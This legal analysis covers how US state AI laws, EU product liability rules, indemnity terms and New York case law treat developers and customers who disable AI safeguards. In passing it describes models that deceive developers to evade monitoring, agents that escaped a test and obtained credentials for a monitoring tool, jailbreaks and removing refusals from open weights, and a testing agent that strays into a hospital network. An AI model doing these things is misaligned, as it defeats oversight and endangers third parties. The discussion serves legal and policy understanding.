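The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers developers that train "frontier" models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Because this threshold is based on computation rather than ability, a developer with more efficient methods could train a dangerous model without having any of these duties for it.

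Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. These are risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving weapons of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a loss of control. The framework must cover how the developer applies safeguards and checks whether they are adequate before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house.

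California's SB 53 lets developers choose their own safeguards but requires them to follow the frameworks they write. A company that promises in its framework to keep a biology classifier on for the public can't simply turn it off. It can revise the framework, but if the change is material, it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If a developer doesn't follow its framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. Lawmakers reduced that maximum from $10 million before passing the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

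Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Removing a safeguard is not an incident in itself. An incident must involve physical injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Deception counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

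July's attack on Hugging Face shows how narrow this is. Nobody reported deaths or a billion dollars in damage, but the agents escaped a test and obtained credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool. The test was meant to measure hacking, not deception, so OpenAI might have had to report the incident under the last part of the definition, but only if the agents had deceived the company and the episode showed enough added risk.

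SB 53 addresses internal use more than most technology laws do. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request. A developer whose staff work with a reduced-safeguard configuration should cover it in that assessment, but SB 53 doesn't require a separate notice each time someone creates such a configuration.

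SB 53 also offers some protection against a leader who orders safeguards off in secret. Employees who manage safety risks may report a substantial danger to the attorney general or federal authorities, and the law bars the company from punishing them for it. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and share those reports with their directors and officers every quarter, though they need not share a report with a director or officer accused in it.

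### New York's additions

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the date Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* still showed in late October. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the amendments that brought the act close to California's SB 53, and much of the final wording is identical in both laws.

The main differences are in enforcement, as the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) shows.

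| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026 | Yes | No |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred |
| Timing of internal-use summaries | Every three months, or a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or a schedule the state agrees to |
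| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Registration | None | Large developers file a statement with the financial regulator every two years |

New York's regulator may also add reporting requirements without a new statute. It could use this power to ask developers which safeguards they have removed, and for whom.

### Must a version for a few customers be disclosed?

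In both states, a developer has to publish a transparency report when it "deploys" a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification or copying, even if the only customer is one bank. A developer doesn't have to publish a report when it gives a model to an outside laboratory mainly for evaluation, as in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute.

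A company that releases a restricted and an unrestricted version together, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, would have to cover the new model in a report if the model passed the compute threshold. It is harder to say whether a new report is required when the developer later lifts another classifier for another partner. The weights are the same, so the developer could argue that it has not modified the model. An opponent could answer that both states define an AI model as a "system", which might include the classifiers around the weights.

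The developer has a large say in what the law requires, because it must explain in its own framework when a model has been "substantially modified" enough to need a new report. If the framework counts only further training, switching off a classifier may never require one. The only restrictions on use that a report must describe are "generally applicable" ones, so it can probably omit an exemption for one customer. The developer may redact details to protect trade secrets or security, but it must explain the redaction where it safely can and keep the full text for five years.

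Developers still may not make materially misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A company that publicly claimed to apply its biology classifier to every user, while knowingly exempting one, could break that rule even if the exemption did not require it to publish a new report.

In Europe, supplying a model commercially to a few customers also counts as putting it on the market. But the provider's explanation goes to the AI Office, so the public may not learn that the version exists.

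### Could federal law override the states?

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A Pentagon contract that required a developer to keep an unrestricted version of a model secret might therefore override the developer's duty to publish a report on that version.

President Trump has tried to weaken state AI laws generally. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes his order of 11 December 2025, in which he told federal agencies to challenge laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order can lead to lawsuits against state statutes, but it can't repeal them.

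Members of Congress have drafted two bills that would override state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the House draft, by the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the Senate draft, which would also give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. Neither had become law by early December, so SB 53 remained in force and the start date of New York's law had not changed.

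### Three removals compared

Suppose Anthropic turns off a cyber classifier for a business partner, a hospital turns off its cloud provider's violence filter, and a stranger removes the refusals from GLM-5.3. In the table, Anthropic's model is assumed to exceed the compute threshold in the state laws.

| Act | European Union | California, and New York from January | What falls in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
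| Developer lifts a block for a partner | Existing duty to assess and reduce systemic risk | Must follow its own framework; new report only if the change is a substantial modification | Public notice of individual exemptions |
| Deployer turns off a cloud filter | Possible provider duties from December 2027, if the system is high-risk and the change is substantial | None | Most ordinary business uses |
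| Stranger modifies open weights | None below the compute threshold, unless the stranger sells or uses a system for a banned or high-risk purpose | None | Nearly everything, including hacking and biology |

Anthropic has duties because it trained the model, and removing the classifier doesn't end them. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer's own changes never create a new model, so the developer remains responsible for every version.

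The hospital's obligations depend more on how it uses the tool than on whether it removes the filter. Summarising trauma notes is probably not on the list of high-risk purposes, though the hospital would also have to check the rules for medical devices. Deciding which emergency patients to treat first is on the list. If the hospital began using the summaries to rank patients, it could become a provider by changing the tool's purpose, whether or not it altered the filter. California's law wouldn't apply in either case, because the hospital hasn't trained a frontier model.

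The stranger escapes the state laws for the same reason. SB 53 counts the computing power a person has used to train a model, and $1,200 buys only a tiny fraction of the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Criminal law would still apply if the stranger broke into a network, but neither regime requires a notice, record or risk assessment before then.

The law applies more readily to the original developer than to those who remove a safeguard. In California, publishing weights for others to modify counts as deployment, so a developer above the threshold must publish its report by the time it releases the weights. In Europe, a provider of an open model with systemic risk must consider before release what people could do after removing the model's refusals.

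## Who is liable when a disabled safeguard leads to harm?

Regulators can fine a company for breaking its duties, but the people it has hurt have to sue for compensation, usually under product liability or negligence law. Different companies may have trained the model, hosted it and removed the safeguard, and somebody else may have used the model to cause the harm, so much of the argument is about which of them should pay.

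### What the contracts cover

Many AI providers indemnify business customers against certain legal claims, but a customer can lose this protection by turning off a filter. The conditions appear in OpenAI's *Service terms*, in the service terms of Google Cloud and AWS, and in Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*. All four indemnities are for intellectual property claims, such as a claim that a model's answer copied a newspaper article.

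| Provider and date of terms | What ends the cover |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2026 | The customer or its users disabled, ignored or did not use relevant filtering or safety features |
| Google, July 2026 | The customer disregards, disables, modifies or circumvents filters or other tools, or has Google do so |
| Amazon, May 2026 | The customer interferes with available filters, fails to enable them or disregards instructions |
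| Microsoft, April 2026 | The customer leaves out a measure on Microsoft's published list |

Microsoft's list of conditions for copyright cover is the easiest to apply. A customer whose product writes open-ended text has to block copyrighted text and jailbreaks, instruct the model to avoid infringement, and keep a report of its own tests for copied material. The violence filter is not on the list, so a hospital that turned it off to summarise trauma notes would keep its cover.

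The same hospital would be less sure of its cover with Amazon, whose terms refer to "available filters and other tools" without limiting them to copyright. A customer could lose the cover without changing anything, because Bedrock applies no guardrail unless somebody sets one up. Amazon's indemnity also covers only a list of its own models and products, which does not include Claude on Bedrock. OpenAI's condition applies only to "relevant" features, but it extends to the acts of the customer's users, so an employer could lose its cover because one employee ignored a warning.

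A customer needs good records to claim on these promises. Amazon requires customers to keep enough records to show they are eligible, and Microsoft requires proof that the listed measures were in place. The log of who changed a filter, and when, could therefore determine the outcome of a copyright claim as well as an internal inquiry.

None of these indemnities would pay for a patient's injury after somebody hacked a hospital, but other contract terms may still shift that cost. For example, a June 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement prohibited customers from bypassing "protective measures or safety mitigations". A customer who did so could owe OpenAI damages. A customer that OpenAI had approved for looser safeguards would have a good defense, because it would not have bypassed anything.

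A contract shifts the cost between the companies that signed it, but it does not bind the patient. Suppose a court holds a developer and a deployer jointly liable for $2 million. The patient can collect the whole sum from the developer, which can then try to recover it from the deployer if their contract allows. If the deployer is bankrupt, the developer bears the loss.

### Europe's new product liability rules

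The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products first put on the market or into use on or after 9 December 2026. Under the original text, coverage started a day later, so neither the new rules nor the old ones would have applied to a product launched on 9 December. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* moved the start date to 9 December.

Each member state has to write the directive into its own law by the same date. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, a law firm's summary, described them as still "racing" to do so. If a state is late, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. National courts would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and the person might have a claim against the state for the delay.

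Models already on sale, such as Fable 5.2, remain under a 1985 directive that left it uncertain whether software was a product. The new directive makes clear that software is a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it through the cloud, and that the developer of an AI system is its manufacturer.

A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it took all reasonable care. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or the public is entitled to expect. Warnings alone do not make an otherwise defective product safe.

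Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive. They can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. The directive does not cover purely financial loss, invasions of privacy or discrimination. A patient injured in a cyberattack on a hospital could therefore claim, but the hospital could not claim for its wrecked servers.

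### Who counts as the manufacturer after a change

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It can't use this defence if the defect comes from software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within its control. Control includes authorising someone else's modification and being able to supply updates. A developer that disables a classifier for a customer, while running the model on the developer's own servers, has control in both senses.

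Somebody else becomes the manufacturer by substantially modifying a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplying it or putting it into commercial use. If product safety law has its own test for a substantial modification, that test applies. Otherwise the change must meet two conditions:

- It alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee.
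- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of an existing one or increases the risk.

Turning off a filter can easily increase the risk, but the change is harder to call unforeseen if the provider built the switch and described it in the manual. The provider therefore tends to remain liable when someone uses an off switch it has assessed, whereas a third party who removes a model's refusals by fine-tuning is more likely to be treated as the manufacturer of the altered version.

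This may put Microsoft in a worse position than Amazon. Microsoft approves each request to turn a filter off, so it authorises the change, whereas Amazon leaves the decision to the customer. An injured person could argue that Amazon consented by supplying the switch. Amazon could point to the directive's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the rules), where the European Union says that a manufacturer does not consent to an added component merely by making the connection technically possible. But that passage concerns adding a part, not removing one. If Amazon won this argument, a provider that reviewed its customers' requests, and so could refuse the most dangerous ones, would carry more liability than one that didn't.

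A substantially modified product also counts as new from the moment of the change, so a developer that removes an important safeguard from an older model next week may bring that model under the new directive.

### Getting the evidence

A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, including summaries the defendant must compile for the purpose. The court must limit the disclosure to what is necessary and protect trade secrets. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes the product was defective.

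The court can also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the harm, if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove. The injured person then has to show only that the defect or the link is likely, and does not have to explain how the model works internally. The defendant can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

The duty to disclose covers only evidence that the defendant has. Under the storage systems that OpenAI and Anthropic designed in 2026, the customer may hold the prompts while the developer holds little more than an alert. The injured person therefore has a practical reason to sue both, because if they sue only the developer, national rules decide whether the customer has to produce its records.

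The court will also presume a defect if a product lacks logging equipment that the law requires. This presumption will help few people harmed by AI before December 2027, when the AI Act's logging rules for high-risk systems begin.

### Open-source models

The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Posting software in a public repository does not by itself count as commercial, so a university that publishes a model's weights for research is probably exempt. But a company that builds such a model into a product it sells is liable for the model's defects.

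Z.ai is harder to classify because it is a business that gives away GLM-5.3's weights. An injured person could argue that the free release promotes Z.ai's paid services, and the directive covers products that a company supplies free of charge in the course of business. Z.ai could reply that it earned nothing from the download. No court has decided the point because the rules do not yet apply.

Suing a manufacturer outside Europe can be slow and expensive, so the directive also makes its European importer or authorised representative liable. But if a European downloads a model straight from a foreign company's page, there may be no importer to sue. A distributor can become liable if it fails to identify its supplier, or a responsible company in the EU, within a month of being asked.

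### Defect and negligence in American law

American product liability is mostly state law. In broad terms, a product has a design defect if the manufacturer could feasibly have made it safer and the risks of the design it chose outweigh the benefits. A manufacturer may also be liable for failing to warn of a danger it knew about or should have discovered.

Negligence depends on the defendant's conduct. The injured person has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused the harm through that failure. Whether the harm was foreseeable affects each of these steps. A company is not usually liable for a kind of harm that no reasonable company would have expected, but courts sometimes decline to impose a duty even when the harm was foreseeable.

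Modular safeguards make part of a design claim easier to prove. A claimant often needs experts to show that a safer design was feasible, but with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic was already selling the safer design at the same price. Anthropic would answer that a model that refuses to write exploits can't do the work that security testers need.

New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, has decided several cases about missing safety equipment on machines and a bus. Applying them to AI is an analogy, and other states have different rules.

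In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a plastics company had bought a moulding machine that stopped when its safety gate was open. The gate got in the way of the company's production method, so it cut a hole in the gate. The machine then caught a worker's hand. The court held that the manufacturer, Reed-Prentice, was not liable, despite evidence that it knew what the customer was doing. Under the court's rule, a manufacturer is not responsible when a buyer destroys a key safety feature after the sale, "however foreseeable that modification may have been".

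The court limited this rule in *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), where someone had removed a forklift's detachable overhead guard before the accident. The court let the claim continue because there was evidence that the manufacturer had designed the forklift for use without the guard. Of these cases, *Lopez* is the closest to a situation where a developer made a classifier easy to remove.

*Liriano v. Hobart* (1998) added a duty to warn. A grocery store had removed the guard from a meat grinder, and a 17-year-old employee lost his hand and part of his forearm. Hobart had sold the grinder with the guard but without a warning against using it without the guard. The court held that a manufacturer can be liable for a missing warning even when *Robinson* rules out a claim about the design. A jury had divided responsibility between the two companies, assigning 5% to Hobart and 95% to the store.

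*Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999) dealt with safety equipment that the buyer had declined. A reversing school bus hit a driver in her employer's yard. The manufacturer had offered an alarm that sounds when the bus reverses, but the employer didn't want the noise. The court held that a product is not defective for lack of an optional safety feature if three conditions are met:

1. The buyer knows the product and its uses thoroughly and is aware of the feature.
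2. The product is not unreasonably dangerous without the feature in some normal circumstances of use.
3. The buyer is in a position to weigh the benefits and risks of going without it, given how it plans to use the product.

*Robinson* fits open weights well but hosted models badly. A developer that releases weights has lost control of them by the time somebody removes the refusals, while a developer that hosts a model keeps control of it and often operates the off switch itself.

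*Scarangella* is the best precedent for a developer that turns off a classifier for a professional security firm. But the bus company in that case knew its own yard. A security firm knows its clients' systems and can judge the risk to them, but it knows nothing about other networks its agent might reach.

*Liriano* suggests that providers should warn customers about what else a switch does, such as removing protection from other applications in the same project. Such a warning could prevent an accident, but it would not stop someone who intends to commit a crime.

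### Where the AI cases stand

The best-known AI injury suits involve conversations with vulnerable people. Matthew and Maria Raine filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in San Francisco in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. In an amended complaint that October, they alleged that OpenAI had relaxed its own safeguards. They said it had once instructed its models to refuse to discuss self-harm, but in May 2024 told them to continue such conversations, and in February 2025 removed self-harm from its list of prohibited content.

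OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 response. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had broken the company's terms by getting around its protective measures.

The alleged changes were to rules for the model's trained behaviour, not to a detachable filter, but the case still shows how differently the law may treat a developer that weakens its own safeguard. OpenAI wrote the rules, so it can't blame a buyer's modification, and its defence depends heavily on its argument about Adam's conduct. The Raines also allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, but that nothing ended the conversations. If they prove this, the flags from that active safeguard will be some of the strongest evidence against the company.

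The estate of Suzanne Adams sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2025. It alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the delusions of her son, who killed her and then himself, and that OpenAI had loosened its safeguards before releasing the model he used. Adams was not the user, so her case is closer to one in which someone harms a stranger with a model's help.

Courts have had little chance to decide whether an AI model is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims about the design of the Character.AI app to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, another case about a teenager's death. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so a jury never considered the design.

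Legislators have proposed more direct answers. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue for defects in federal court. A deployer that substantially modified a system could be liable as if it were the developer. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead protect developers who publish enough about how their models work from some suits over professionals' use of AI. Both bills will lapse in early January unless Congress passes them first.

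Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Because the law covers those who modified a system, it also applies to someone who removed a safeguard.

### One injury, four routes

Suppose an AI model writes an exploit that alters the doses in a hospital's medication system, and a patient suffers lasting kidney damage. The patient could sue the hospital for poor security in any case, but who else they could sue depends on how the model's safeguard was disabled.

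| Route | What happened | Likely defendants | Record that would decide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block lifted for a vetted customer | A testing firm's agent strays from a client's network into the hospital's | The firm and the developer | The agent's instructions and actions |
| Filter turned off by the deployer | A software supplier turns off the jailbreak filter on its support agent, and an attacker takes the agent over | The supplier, the cloud host and the developer | The attacker's message and the settings log |
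| Stolen vetted account | A thief uses a testing firm's API key | The firm and the developer | The sign-in log and the time of the first alert |
| Modified open weights | An attacker removes the refusals from a downloaded model | The developer and anyone who supplied the altered version | Files on the attacker's computer |

The vetted customer, a testing firm, is the easier target for the patient because it chose the task and started the agent. The firm would argue that it set proper limits and the model exceeded them. The patient's best argument against the developer is that it removed a classifier that would probably have blocked the exploit, even though July's incidents had shown that agents can stray. The developer would reply, as in *Scarangella*, that an expert customer knowingly chose a tool without the safeguard because its work required one.

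That reply is weaker in Europe. The developer authorised the change, so it can't say that the danger arose outside its control. It would have to persuade the court that the model was as safe as the public could expect a professional security tool to be. The agent's log matters in either place because it can show what the firm told the agent to do. The fault looks like the model's if the firm confined the agent to the client's addresses and the agent attacked the hospital anyway, but it looks like the firm's if the instruction was to "test everything you can reach".

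The patient would argue that removing the deployer's jailbreak filter from an agent that could reach a medication system was careless. In Europe, the supplier is also the manufacturer of the support product, so the patient must prove a defect but not carelessness. The supplier's best defence is that the filter would have missed the attack, which is plausible because no filter catches every attack.

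An expert could test whether turning off the filter made a difference by running the attacker's message through the same version of the filter at its old setting. If the filter blocked the message, the supplier's defence would fail. If the message got through repeatedly, turning the filter off probably made no difference. Nobody can run this test if the supplier deleted the message.

The cloud host would cite *Robinson* because the customer disabled the filter, while the patient would cite *Lopez* because the host sold the filter with an off switch. The settings log would record which administrator disabled the filter and whether the host had approved the change. To hold the model's developer liable, the patient would have to show that the model itself was defective, perhaps because it followed the attacker's instructions too readily.

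Neither company could easily argue that the theft of the account was unforeseeable. Anthropic limits API keys to seven days because thieves steal them, and a firm still using a month-old key would have broken that limit. The patient could also accuse the developer of missing obvious signs of theft in the account's traffic.

Both defendants would blame the thief. New York courts can be receptive to that defence. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), the Court of Appeals held that gun manufacturers owed no duty of care in their marketing to people whom criminals shot with illegally obtained handguns. The defence is much weaker under the European directive, because a third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if a defect also contributed to the harm. The recitals give the example of a third party exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. The patient would still need to prove the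 defect. Poor protection against stolen keys is more likely to count as one than the model's ability to write exploits, because the customer wanted the model for that ability.

The sign-in log would show how old the key was and where the thief used it, and the alert record would show who could have stopped the attack. If the first alert went only to the testing firm and nobody there read it in time, the firm's legal position would be much worse than the developer's.

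The developer is best protected when the model's weights are open. *Robinson* would help it in New York, and in Europe it could argue that the attacker modified the model outside its control, or that the open-source exclusion applies. The patient's best argument is that the developer published a dangerous model knowing that a stranger could easily remove its refusals.

The patient would have a stronger claim against the developer if the attacker had not modified the weights. If a simple jailbreak was enough, as it often was in Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, the weakness was there when the developer released the model. In Europe, somebody who removed the refusals and sold the altered version could count as its manufacturer, but a hobbyist who gave it away probably wouldn't.

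If the police seized the attacker's computer, an investigator could compare the model file with the published one to see whether anyone had changed it. The saved prompts might show how the attacker got the exploit. Without the computer, the patient may be unable to prove which model wrote the code. In Europe, the three-year limit on bringing a claim starts only when the patient could reasonably have identified a liable company, but the right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product went on the market.
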